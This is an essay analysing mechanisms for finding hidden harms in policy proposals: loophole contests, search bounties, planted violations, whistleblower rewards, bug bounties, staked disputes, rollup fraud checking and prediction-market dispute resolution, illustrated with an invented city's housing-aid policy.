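Shubik published his proposal in May 2009. He thought governments in trouble pass hasty laws, and that entrepreneurs and their lawyers then find the loopholes. Armies had tested their plans in war games since the Prussians took up the practice in the early 1800s, and he wanted lawmakers to test bills the same way. A small war-gaming group in the US Justice Department would build a game around each major new bill and run it with 10 or 20 players at a time. Any lawyer or student at an accredited law school could apply, and a panel chosen by a body such as the American Bar Association would pick the players. The $1 million prize would go to whoever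 found the worst loophole.

Shubik expected the contest to attract young lawyers and students, who would want the prestige as well as the money, but few established firms. Those firms stand to make tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars if the loopholes remain. A firm that already knows of a loophole does better to keep quiet and advise clients on how to use it, so the contest relies on outsiders to find loopholes that some firms may already know about.

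The invented city could run such a contest on its constraint list before any developer submits a proposal. It could ask players to design a policy that obeys both rules on housing aid but harms tenants as much as possible. If a student thought of requiring monthly renewal in person, the council could deal with it in advance. The judges would have an easier job than the adjudicator in a challenge, because they would only have to rank the entries, not decide whether any was harmful enough to reject. But if players found 20 loopholes and the council closed only the worst, proposers could use the other 19 unless the city kept them secret. No contest can cover every later proposal, so the city would still need people to examine the proposals themselves.

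### Who decides to search

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a group of people who each decide whether to look for something hidden, such as a bug in a program. Each person knows their own search cost but not the others'. In the city, a housing lawyer might need $5,000 worth of time to study the developer's proposal, and a newcomer $50,000. Everyone who searches has the same chance *q* of finding the harm. If several people find it, one of them is chosen at random to receive the bounty.

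Suppose the bounty is $100,000 and *q* is one half. Someone who searches alone wins $50,000 on average. If one rival also searches, the average falls to $37,500, because both may find the harm and only one gets the money. With two rivals it is about $29,200. A person whose search would cost $40,000 would therefore go ahead only if they expected no rivals.

Since people differ only in their costs, there is a single cutoff *c*. Those with costs below it search, and those with costs above it don't. At the cutoff, the cost of searching equals the expected winnings:

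*c* = *V* × *P* / (*nF*)

Here *V* is the bounty, *n* is the number of people who could search, and *F* is the share of them with costs below the cutoff, so *nF* is the expected number of searchers. *P* = 1 − (1 − *qF*)^*n* is the chance that at least one person finds the harm. The cutoff rises with the bounty but falls as *n* grows, because each person expects more rivals.

Inviting more people can therefore make discovery less likely. In one example in *Crowdsearch*, searching costs most people nearly the full value of the prize, and only a few can search cheaply. Going from two potential searchers to four lowers the chance of discovery from 31.1% to 29.2%. This happens only when the object is fairly easy to find. When it is hard to find, extra people add less competition, and the chance of discovery rises with the size of the crowd.

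Even an unlimited crowd may miss the harm. Another example, converted to dollars, has a $100,000 prize, search costs spread evenly between $25,000 and $125,000, and a one-half chance of success for each searcher. The chance that somebody finds the object is 48% with 10 potential searchers, 74% with 100 and 79% with 1,000, and it never reaches 80%. However large the crowd, only about three people on average decide that the search is worth its cost. If the costs run from zero to $100,000 instead, 100 potential searchers are enough for a 99% chance.

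The people who can find hidden harm with the least effort therefore matter more than the number of people searching. The city would probably gain more from publishing its staffing plans and renewal records in a usable form than from advertising the bounty to another thousand people. It would also gain from a tenants' union or a law school clinic that wants to read proposals anyway.

### Planting a violation

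If most proposals are sound, even skilled challengers will earn nothing from most searches. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests that software companies deliberately insert a known bug and pay for finding it, as they do for real bugs. A city could similarly plant a known violation in a proposal, so that challengers sometimes earn a bounty even when the proposal itself does no harm.

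Their worked example is small enough to follow. There are two potential searchers, with costs anywhere between $0 and $100,000 (the paper gives no currency). A real fault exists half the time, and a searcher who looks for it finds it half the time. Finding it is worth $200,000 to the city, which can promise only $50,000 in prizes. If the whole sum goes on the real fault, people search when their costs are below about $12,100, and if there is a real fault, the chance that somebody finds it is 12%. If the city moves about $16,000 of the $50,000 to a planted fault that every searcher is sure to find, the cutoff rises to about $22,200 and the chance of finding a real fault, if there is one, to 21%. The city's average gain, after it pays the prizes, increases from about $8,800 to $11,100. (The paper prints a different split, which gives a cutoff of about $25,400 in its own equation.)

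If the city could promise more than about $94,000, it could reach the best cutoff with the real bounty alone. A planted fault is useful when the prize fund is too small to attract enough searchers, which is more likely when real faults are common or costly. One planted fault is enough, and in the model it should be as easy to find as possible, since its only purpose is to attract searchers.

That last result assumes that a person who decides to search looks for everything at once, which may not hold for policies. In the city, a challenger could spot an easy plant on page two, claim the prize and never read the section on renewals. A harder plant would make challengers read further but would attract fewer of them.

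It is also less obvious what the city would plant. It could submit an invented proposal, or add a false clause to the challengers' copy of a real one, for example that the renewal office will send reminders only by email. Engineers can remove a planted bug before they release the program, but a proposal is public, so a false clause could move the decision market and frighten tenants who depend on the aid. It could even become law if nobody found it and the city forgot to remove it.

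Planting faults also gives officials an excuse, since one who slipped in a favor for a friend could say, when a challenger noticed, that it was a test. Gersbach and colleagues describe several ways to prove that a fault was planted. A notary can record it before the search begins, or the institution can publish a coded fingerprint of the altered text and reveal the text afterwards. Either method would stop officials from inventing a test after the fact, but someone who knows where the fault is could still tell a relative, who then collects the prize.

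A more basic limit is that the city can plant only harms it has already thought of, while it needs challengers mainly to find harms it hasn't. If every planted harm in the past three years concerned opening hours or paperwork, experienced challengers would learn to look there first.

Plants could still give the city useful information. If nobody reports a plant, the lack of challenges to the rest of the proposal is only weak evidence that the rest is safe. Plants can also help an adjudicator choose which reports to read first. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of the reports on major software bounty platforms are valid, and suggest giving priority to people who also found the planted bug.

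### How large the bounty should be

The same model gives a rough idea of how large the bounty should be. Suppose the crowd is large, the cheapest searches cost $10,000, each search has a 0.3 chance of success, and the harm is the tenants' $30 million loss. If the city knew a harm existed, the best bounty would be about $227,000. This is less than 1% of the loss because a bounty has to cover the cost of searching, not the value of what people find.

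But the city doesn't know which proposals are harmful. If only 5% are, the best bounty is about $2.6 million. Searchers win nothing on 19 proposals out of 20, so the bounty on the twentieth has to cover the cost of searching all 20. With that bounty, about 13 people search each proposal, and when a proposal is harmful, they find the harm 98% of the time. This costs the city an average of about $127,000 per proposal.

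An easy planted violation with a prize of about $127,000 would attract the same 13 people at the same average cost, but the city would be promising $127,000 that it will certainly pay instead of $2.6 million that it will seldom pay. That should also appeal to challengers who can't afford a long run of losses. The city would still need a bounty for real harms. In the model, people report whatever they find, but a challenger with nothing to gain from a real harm might not bother to document it, or might accept money from the developer to keep quiet.

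### Who should pay

If the treasury pays the bounties, everyone who benefits from better policies shares the cost. But a council that favors a particular developer could let the fund run low when that developer's proposal comes up. A fixed rule for topping up the fund would make this harder.

The tenants have the most to gain, and $2.6 million split among 10,000 claimants is only $260 each. Each claimant, however, would do best by letting the others pay. The city could deduct the money from their aid, but that would mean charging poor households for protection they had already been promised in the constraint list.

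Proposers could pay a flat fee, as they already do to submit a policy under Hanson's design. A fee of $127,000 would cover the average search. The developer could easily afford it, but a tenants' association that wanted the office to open in the evenings could not.

The remaining source is a penalty on proposers whose proposals are judged harmful. Adjudicators make mistakes, so a penalty meant only for the guilty would sometimes fall on people whose proposals are harmless. Suppose somebody challenges every proposal, and the earlier adjudicator upholds 80% of sound challenges and 10% of unsound ones. The developer then has a one-in-five chance of keeping his $20 million, so the penalty must be more than $5 million to make his plan unprofitable on average. With a penalty that large, a harmless proposal has a one-in-ten chance of costing its proposer $5 million. Nobody would submit one unless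 it was worth at least $556,000 to them, and the city would lose many small improvements without hearing of them.

Paying the whole penalty to the challenger creates another problem, which William Landes and Richard Posner described in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm. A government can catch one violator in ten and fine each one caught $10 million, so that the average penalty per violation equals the harm. This saves money because raising a fine costs less than hiring investigators. But if private enforcers keep the fines, $10 million will attract more of them, and they will catch more than one violator in ten. The average penalty will then exceed the harm, and society will have spent too much on enforcement. The city could avoid this by basing the bounty on the cost of searching, setting the penalty high enough to deter violations, and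 putting any difference into the fund.

### What the False Claims Act has achieved

The best-documented large bounty system is the US False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly claim government money on false grounds. It lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, in cases known as qui tam suits. A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

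The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* gives the totals since October 1986, when Congress strengthened the rewards. Whistleblowers filed 18,253 suits, which led to $61 billion in settlements and judgments, and received about $10 billion. The $6.8 billion for 2025 may shrink. *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that about $2.8 billion of it came from three verdicts then under appeal.

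These totals don't show how much fraud would have come to light without the rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Rewards were mostly available in health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers. They also checked whether rewards had encouraged baseless suits, and found a smaller share of frivolous cases in health care than elsewhere. The study is reasonable evidence that money makes people come forward, although the sample includes only 27 employee whistleblowers and health care may differ from other industries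 in unmeasured ways.

The study also suggests that information from insiders is expensive. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The three whistleblowers in the sample with settled reward cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In the city, the best challenger may be the analyst who wrote the developer's unpublished study of missed renewals, and a bounty based on $10,000 of research time won't persuade that person to risk a career.

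Rewards may also deter harm before anyone has to expose it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis examined several successful suits about Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred nearly $19 billion in costs. Because he chose successful suits, the ratio may not hold for the whole system. A city that judged its bounties only by upheld challenges would miss the proposals that developers dropped for fear of being challenged.

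The Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's suit or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone. Officials don't decide only on the strength of the case, which seems to make their choice a less reliable way to screen private challengers. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found substantial evidence that limited resources and the identity of the defendant also influenced them. According to a Stanford Law School article on his research, they were less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defense contractors. Li (2025), in *Revisiting the False Claims Act*, adds that the department rarely uses its powers to control the suits it doesn't join.

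If the city let an official decide which challenges went ahead, the largest developers might benefit. Letting challengers continue without official support would reduce this risk. Between 1986 and 2025, suits that the government declined to join brought in nearly $7.9 billion, or 13% of all whistleblower recoveries. A challenger who often loses is not necessarily a nuisance. Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that people who brought several suits won less often than people who brought only one, but recovered substantially more when they did win.

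### What happened when Google paid more

Software bounties provide a cleaner test of how much the size of the reward matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies a change that Google made in July 2024, after more than a decade of roughly constant rewards in its main program. Google raised the maximum for bugs in the most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. The paper compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, stopping at the end of 2024, before such programs received large numbers of AI-written reports.

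The average payment per bug rose 177%, but the number of bugs rose only 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. The response was much stronger for the most valuable reports. Those that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, or 211%, while the average payment for them rose 157%. Google also received three more bugs a month in its most sensitive systems, where it had previously received very few. Two other Google programs, which kept their published rewards unchanged, had no significant increase.

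Some of this could be coincidence, since Google didn't assign the higher rewards at random and there were few top bugs. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for bugs in the most sensitive systems, but no clear one for the total.

Higher pay brought in a small group of very productive newcomers, and existing participants shifted toward harder targets, but the number of newcomers each month didn't rise. These results fit the crowdsearch model, in which a larger prize attracts people whose searches cost more. They also suggest that the city should pay far more for exposing a mass loss of aid than for exposing a badly worded form.

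Some of those skilled newcomers may have come from other companies' programs. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), an analysis of 35 programs on the bounty platform HackerOne, found that each new program reduced reports to the existing ones, and reduced them more when it paid more. A city that doubled its bounty might therefore leave a neighboring city with fewer challengers. Google also has a version of Shubik's problem. Wang and colleagues report that brokers who buy unreported bugs tend to offer far more than official programs do, although the brokers want only a few kinds of bugs.

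### Paying for harm when no rule was broken

Both bodies of evidence come from systems that reward proof of a breach. A whistleblower has to show that a company knowingly made a false claim, and Google's researchers have to show that an attacker could do something the software should prevent. Private suits also help shape what a law requires, a process Engstrom (2016) studied in some 6,000 False Claims Act cases. But those suits start from a statute that forbids something, whereas the city would be paying for a judgment about purpose and a forecast.

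The source of the money also differs. Under the False Claims Act, the reward comes out of what the defendant repays. A challenge that succeeds before a proposal is adopted prevents the loss, so there is no repayment to share.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that larger rewards make skilled people search harder and report more of what they know. It doesn't show that an adjudicator could tell their sound challenges from their unsound ones, which matters more when the bounty is large. If the adjudicator upholds only 80% of sound challenges, the $2.6 million bounty has to rise to about $3.2 million to attract the same searchers. If the same adjudicator upholds 10% of unsound challenges, a baseless challenge that takes a weekend to write is worth $320,000 on average. To make such challenges unprofitable, the city would have to require a bond of about $360,000, which few law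 students could afford.

Planted violations avoid part of this difficulty because the city knows where it put them and can check a claim to have found one without arguing about purpose. The city could fund most of the searching through prizes for planted violations and keep the bounty for real harms fairly small, which would allow a smaller bond. But a developer could also outbid a smaller bounty more easily.

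## Challenge markets and staked disputes

Someone who claims a bounty and fails loses only time, unless the city also requires a bond. In a challenge market, people stake or trade their own money on whether a proposal will be found harmful, so anyone who is wrong loses money. A futarchy already has a decision market on every proposal, so a second kind of market may seem redundant.

### What the decision market leaves out

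In the invented city, a tenant who expects to lose her aid can't profit from warning the traders, because her departure would raise the median income they are betting on. She would need an asset that pays when tenants lose their aid, and the exchange doesn't offer one.

Decision markets can fail to stop a harm even when the harm lowers the value of what is being traded. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, works through several cases in an organization that makes decisions based on the price of its own token. The organization adopts a proposal if the token trades at least 2% higher in the market for adoption than in the market for rejection.

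In one case, a proposer asks the treasury to pay his own firm $1 million for consulting that the organization doesn't need. Skeptics think the token would be worth 98 cents after adoption, and it trades at $1 in the rejection market. To win, the proposer has to hold the adoption price at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents for every token the skeptics sell him. If they sell 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on the trades and collects $1 million. They would have to sell 25 million for him to just break even. If the proposal fails anyway, his trades are void and he loses only the cost of submitting it.

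The skeptics may not sell that many. A holder who sells in the adoption market gives up the token if the proposal passes, and one who likes the organization's prospects may prefer to keep a token that has lost 2% of its value. The organization could also let outsiders bet on a fall, but they would risk losing money if the consultant turned out to be better than he looks.

A second proposer exploits that risk. He asks for $750,000 for a package of trading services worth $150,000 and says the partners and terms must stay confidential until approval. A skeptic who sells a million tokens at $1.02 makes $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks, but loses $60,000 if the secret terms turn out to be excellent. If she puts the chance of excellent terms at 40%, she loses an average of $8,400 by trading, so she stays out, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad. She would have to be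 about 70% sure it was bad before selling made sense. She also can't tell from the secrecy that the proposal is bad, because someone with a good plan can gain by buying tokens cheaply while the details are secret and revealing them later.

The post concludes that somebody has to review proposals before trading opens and reject the vague or abusive ones. Everyone else then has to trust the reviewers, who could admit harmful proposals of their own and block proposals meant to undo them.

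One reader replied that the $1 million payment would lower the token's price more than the example assumes, because people would expect an organization that pays one useless consultant to pay others. He recalled a man who asked Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, to hire him at above the market rate while it was cutting costs. The salary might have cost the organization 1% or 2% of its value, but the reader would have valued its token 5–10% lower if the proposal had passed. With a discount of that size, the consultant in the example would overpay by 7 to 12 cents on each of 10 million tokens. He would lose $700,000 to $1.2 million, which might be enough to stop him.

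The post's author answered that traders judge each proposal separately, so adopting one bad proposal doesn't in itself make the next one pass. It may attract more scrutiny as well as imitators. Many holders would also keep their tokens despite the larger discount. Neither side had data. Even if the reader is right, his argument helps only people who own something that falls in price when the harm occurs. If traders expected the city to adopt many plans like the developer's, they would forecast an even higher median.

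### Asking the losers for a price

*Disparate impact* (2010), a blog post that grew out of an online futarchy discussion group, proposes compensating the people a policy would hurt. Each citizen would state what a proposal is worth to them, with a negative figure if it would hurt them. A formula would then calculate payments from those who gain to those who lose. If the formula produced no suitable payments, the proposal would fail, whatever the decision market predicted. In the city example, the developer's $20 million gain can't cover the tenants' $30 million loss, so the plan would fail unless other residents gained enough to make up the difference.

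Claimants have an obvious incentive to exaggerate. If the loss falls on 10,000 tenants, it averages $3,000 each. A tenant who claims $30,000 instead raises the total only from $30 million to $30.027 million, which hardly affects the outcome but may bring her ten times as much money. If every tenant does this, the claims total $300 million, and exaggeration on that scale would block proposals that do far more good than harm. The possibility of a veto is supposed to discourage exaggeration, because people who claim too much may block the proposal and lose their own windfall, but a single claimant among thousands has little reason to worry about that. The formula also cannot distinguish a person who would really suffer from one who is mistaken or bluffing.

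The last version in the post repeatedly divides the citizens into a higher-claiming and a lower-claiming half, and bases payments on the median claim in each half. An extreme claim then has no more influence than a moderate one. This limits bluffing, but it also ignores the size of a real extreme loss. The author didn't think the scheme really worked.

A challenge procedure needs only one person to prove the harm to an adjudicator, so it doesn't require everyone to report an honest figure. It can also make the challenger pay for bringing a bad case.

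### Staking a bond on a dispute

In a staked dispute, a proposal takes effect after a waiting period unless somebody posts a bond against it. An adjudicator reviews the proposal only if somebody does. This gives adjudicators less power than officials who review every proposal in advance, because adjudicators can't block a proposal that nobody has disputed.

Suppose a challenger has noticed the problem with monthly renewal. Preparing the case costs *c*. If she wins, she gets her bond back and a reward *R*, and if she loses, she forfeits the bond *D*. With a chance *p* of winning, she should go ahead if

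*pR* − (1 − *p*)*D* > *c*

which is the same as *p* > (*c* + *D*)/(*R* + *D*). If the reward is $500,000, the bond $100,000 and the cost of the case $40,000, the break-even chance is 140,000/600,000, or about 23%. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| No bond | 8% |
| Bond of $360,000 | 47% |
| Reward of $1 million | 13% |
| Case that costs only $2,000 | 17% |

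If the adjudicator upholds 80% of sound challenges and 10% of unsound ones, as assumed earlier, a 23% chance of winning corresponds to a 19% chance that the harm is real. That is well below the 40% at which the city should reject the plan. The threshold for challenging a plan probably should be lower than the threshold for rejecting it, since a hearing can bring out evidence that the challenger lacks. At these figures, a baseless challenge that costs $2,000 to write and wins a tenth of the time loses an average of $42,000.

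Once she has done the research, the $40,000 is spent whether or not she files, so she should file if her chance of winning is above 100,000/600,000, or about 17%. Someone whose research turns up less than she hoped may file a case she wouldn't have started had she known her odds. The formula also leaves out the cost of studying proposals in which she found nothing.

### Betting on what a later panel will find

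A staked dispute needs one person confident enough to stake $100,000. The city could instead let many people trade small amounts on what a panel will later conclude. In *Predictive Decisionmaking*, Abramowicz (2006) uses the title phrase for any legal arrangement that decides by an explicit prediction, often of a future ruling, rather than by an official's own judgment of what is right. His opening example is a state that grants driver's licenses only to people who can buy car insurance at a fairly low price. Insurers lose money on bad drivers, so they have a reason to identify them, and the state doesn't need to list warning signs.

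In the city, an exchange could sell an asset that pays $1 if a panel, drawn by lot next year, finds that a proposal would harm a protected interest. The city would reject any proposal whose asset traded above 40 cents. Abramowicz argues that schemes like this leave fewer loopholes than detailed rules because the decision depends on a broad question, with no precise wording to satisfy. They should also be more consistent than a single judge. Nobody knows who will be on the panel, so traders have to forecast what a typical panel would say, and an unusual panel's finding wouldn't change the city's decision.

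Lobbying should be less of a problem too. By the time the panel meets, the city has already adopted or rejected the plan, so the developer has little reason to spend money persuading the panel. Abramowicz adds that such rulings may work best if they set no precedent. Otherwise traders would forecast how the next panel will apply the last ruling, and proposers could study the rulings as they once studied the rules.

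The panel needn't hear every case. Abramowicz suggests "probabilistic discipline", in which a later decision-maker reviews only some of the predictions. This saves money but weakens traders' incentive to trade. Suppose a trader believes the panel has a 60% chance of finding harm, and the price is 40 cents. If the panel hears every case, she expects to make 20 cents on each share. If it hears one in ten and the exchange refunds the other trades, she expects to make 2 cents, or 5% on money she can't use for a year.

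Abramowicz proposes larger fines for wrong advice in lawyers' opinion letters that courts seldom examine. If a court will examine one letter in ten, a lawyer whose advice proves wrong would pay ten times the fee. The exchange could similarly multiply gains and losses by ten in the cases the panel hears. But traders would then have to deposit ten times as much to cover their possible losses, so the return on their money would still be 5%.

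Rare reviews also make it cheaper to manipulate the price. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the panel would find harm, and the developer keeps the price at 40 cents by selling to everyone who wants to buy. If the panel hears every case, he loses an average of 30 cents per share. Other people would have to buy about 67 million shares, for $27 million, before his losses exceeded the $20 million he makes from the plan. If the panel hears one case in ten, they would have to buy 667 million shares, for $267 million.

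Requiring the developer to insure a small part of the tenants' possible losses is another way to get a forecast, because the risk can be inferred from the premium. Abramowicz considers such partial insurance for safety regulation and notes that a regulated firm could secretly pay the insurer to quote a low price. An open market offers some protection, since outsiders with enough money can profit by betting against a price that looks too low.

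Abramowicz recommends no particular scheme, and two of the dangers he lists apply directly to the tenants. One is miscalibration, where the market predicts something other than what matters. If most panelists own their homes and regard a monthly visit as a minor nuisance, traders will forecast that view accurately and the price will stay low. The other is inaccuracy. Nobody can know how well such a market forecasts until someone has tried it, and few governments will try it without that evidence. Abramowicz thinks markets have the best chance of overcoming this problem because they can run without legal effect. The city could run one for a couple of years without acting on the price, then compare the price with what the panels found.

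### When trades depend on adoption

With any forecasting design, the city would have to decide what happens to the trades if it rejects the proposal. Canceling them would let the panel examine what the policy actually did, but it would also bring back a bias that affects decision markets.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is always heads. An asset for each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads, but the organizers will flip only the coin with the higher price and cancel the trades on the other. A day before trading ends, they reveal which way coin B lands. If it is always tails, its price collapses, they flip coin A, and B's buyers get refunds. People who buy B early therefore pay only if it is always heads, so its price rises toward $1, although A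 was the better choice at that point. In an experiment with this setup, traders bid B far above A.

Hanson accepts that prices are biased whenever new information comes out after traders set them but before the decision is made. A proposer can arrange this on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives another case, in which someone requests $600,000 for an advertising campaign before it is known whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if traders expect the proposal to pass only if the exchange joins, they will price it as a gain of $600,000.

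In a market that forecasts harm, the bias makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose monthly renewal is equally likely to cut off aid to 2,000 tenants or to none. The city plans a trial at one office and will adopt the policy only if the trial shows no harm. If traders bet on the number of tenants cut off, and their trades are cancelled unless the city adopts the policy, the market's forecast would be roughly zero from the first day. That forecast would be correct if the city runs the trial. But if an official relied on it to skip the trial and adopt the policy, the expected number of tenants losing aid would be 1,000.

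As remedies, Hanson proposes that people who know what the decision-makers know be allowed to trade, and that officials announce the time of a decision just before they make it. If the date is uncertain, each possible date can have its own market, with waiting as one of the options. Making some decisions at random also removes the bias, but a city could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to cut off tenants' aid. It could instead open the harm market only after the trial results are public, and choose its panel's cases at random from both adopted and rejected proposals. For the rejected ones, the panel would have to judge a forecast without seeing any results.

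### Why people stop checking

Bonds and markets both rely on people who study proposals, but these people have less to gain as proposals get better. Blockchain developers call this the verifier's dilemma. If cheating is rare, checking is unprofitable, so people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable.

Landis (2023) formally modeled the dilemma in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts the results there. The results stand unless a checker proves them wrong within a set period, usually seven days, so a rollup works much like a staked dispute.

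The model has one operator and one checker, who can pay for a search that reveals any fraud. In Landis's example, both stake the same amount. For a stake of $240,000, the search costs $10,000 and an undetected fraud is worth $5.76 million to the operator. A checker who exposes a fraud receives half the operator's stake, and the system destroys the other half so that an operator can't recover the whole sum through an ally. A checker who makes a false accusation loses their stake.

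If searching were free, the checker would always search and the operator would always be honest. When a search costs $10,000, neither can stick to one strategy. If the operator never cheats, the checker saves money by not searching. If the checker never searches, the operator can make $5.76 million by cheating, and once the operator cheats, the checker can make $110,000 by searching. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither able to gain by changing strategy.

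Searching breaks even for the checker when the chance of fraud times the $120,000 reward equals the $10,000 cost of the search, so the operator cheats one time in 12. Cheating breaks even for the operator when the average gain from missed frauds equals the average loss from detected ones, which happens when the checker skips one search in 25. About one result in 300 is therefore an undetected fraud.

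Landis gives different odds for the same example, in which the operator is honest about 70% of the time and the checker skips a fifth of the searches, usually making an accusation anyway. Those odds bring the checker's overall earnings to zero, but the checker would do better by always searching. With that much fraud, a search would earn $26,250 on average and a blind accusation would lose $131,250. The corrected figures are less alarming, but Landis's main conclusion still holds because some fraud remains and some of it succeeds.

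Doubling the operator's stake reduces undetected fraud only slightly, from one result in 300 to one in 312. The operator cheats less often, one time in 24, but because it has more to lose, less checking is enough to deter it, and the checker skips one search in 13. Halving the cost of a search would reduce undetected fraud to one result in 600. This is another reason for the city to publish staffing plans and renewal records before raising the bounty. The comparison with a rollup is optimistic, however, because in a rollup a search always finds the fraud and the ruling is always right.

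### Keeping the checkers awake

Landis considers having a program check some results at random, without waiting for a challenge. In his example, the gain from cheating is 24 times the stake, so this deters fraud only if the program checks more than 96% of the results, which saves almost no checking. A developer who could make $20 million and would forfeit $5 million would need to face a more than 80% chance of being checked. To deter him by checking one proposal in ten, the city would have to threaten a loss of more than $180 million.

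Deliberate mistakes, which resemble the planted violations a city could use, have a different weakness. Presumably only certain operators, such as those run by the rollup's own foundation, would make them, so checkers might look only at those operators' work.

Landis also suggests hiding rewards that a person can find by searching properly but not by guessing. If the average reward at least covers the cost of searching, checking pays even when everyone is honest. Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Proof of Diligence*. Each checker reruns the transactions and combines a summary of every step with a private key to produce a number that works like a lottery ticket, and certain numbers win a payment. Somebody who skipped the work can't produce a valid ticket, and one checker's ticket is useless to another.

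Checkers could still save effort by letting one of them do the work and share the summary. Sheng and colleagues found that the incentives tended to favor this, and added a secret reward for any member of such a group who reports the others. They ran the system with ten operators on a test network. The city has no computation to rerun, and it is hard to think of a reward that someone could find only by imagining how a policy might hurt people.

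The alternative is to penalize inattention. In the randomized attention test that Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designed for rollups, a program occasionally picks one registered checker and asks for two numbers that go into the posted result. A checker who has followed the transactions will have them already. One who hasn't will miss the deadline and lose part of a deposit. Paying attention is worthwhile if

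*cost of checking* ≤ (*chance of a test* / *number of checkers*) × *penalty*

Lee assumes that running a checking computer costs $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods is enough, so each checker would face one about every 75 days. The condition doesn't depend on anyone cheating, and it still holds if a dishonest operator can avoid triggering a test during the fraud.

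These cheap terms depend on the 14 cents. Suppose the city had ten registered reviewers and each spent $10,000 worth of time reading a proposal carefully. If the city tested one reviewer on every proposal, the penalty would have to be at least $100,000. With tests as rare as Lee's, the penalty would have to be about $36 million.

Passing a test also shows only what the test measures. Lee notes that a checker who follows the transactions correctly may still be unable to prove a fraud, and mentions a faulty configuration on the rollup Kroma in 2024. Similarly, a reviewer in the city could correctly answer that claimants must renew at the main office without considering who can't get there.

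### How UMA and Kleros settle disputes

The largest working examples of staked disputes concern questions of fact. Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections and sports matches, uses UMA to decide who won each bet. UMA is an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with facts about the outside world.

Approved proposers post a bond with their answer, typically $750 according to the trading site NexusFi. If nobody disputes the answer within the challenge period, UMA accepts it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives this period as two hours to two days. A dispute can lead to a new proposal or to a vote by holders of UMA's token. The holders vote in secret, reveal their votes afterwards and lose money if they chose the wrong answer. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours. In spring 2025, UMA raised the share of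 votes needed for a ruling from a simple majority to 65%. If no answer reaches that share, the question goes to another round.

The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* describes a 2026 case in which traders had bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. People twice proposed the answer "No", challengers disputed it both times, and the question went to the token holders.

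Such disputes are rare, though the rate depends on what one counts. UMA reported in spring 2025 that 2% of all proposed answers were disputed, and the 2026 paper on AI oracles puts the share at about 1.5%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found disputes in 558 of the 140,582 Polymarket events listed by late October 2025, or 0.4%, but its total included events that were still open. Oraclemangle, an anonymous dataset, has 1,654 disputes in more than 164,000 markets up to April 2026, or about 1%.

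According to UMA, more than 80% of these disputes were about timing, because someone had proposed an answer too early, so most have little in common with a dispute over tenants' housing. Challengers disputed the accuracy of only about 0.4% of all answers. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains that Polymarket opens each question to proposals as soon as it creates the market, which makes it easy to propose an answer too early.

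UMA reduced such mistakes by restricting who could propose answers. From September 2025, Polymarket could limit a market to approved proposers. To qualify, proposers later needed at least five recent proposals and 95% accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. Anyone could still dispute an answer. In a city, the same rule would favor developers with long records and shut out a tenants' association making its first proposal.

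A low dispute rate could mean that the answers are good or that few people check them. On Polymarket, large bets give people a reason to check. Someone who has bet $50,000 on "Yes" will look closely at a proposed "No". The bond gives them much less reason, because even if a successful challenger received all of the other side's $750, that would pay for an hour or two of work, not a $40,000 investigation. The tenants in the city have no large bets, and with an average of $3,000 each at risk, few would pay for a case alone.

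An interest in the outcome is less desirable in the people who decide a dispute. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some UMA voters held bets in the markets they ruled on. Traders had already complained of unfairness in 2025, after a ruling on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit.

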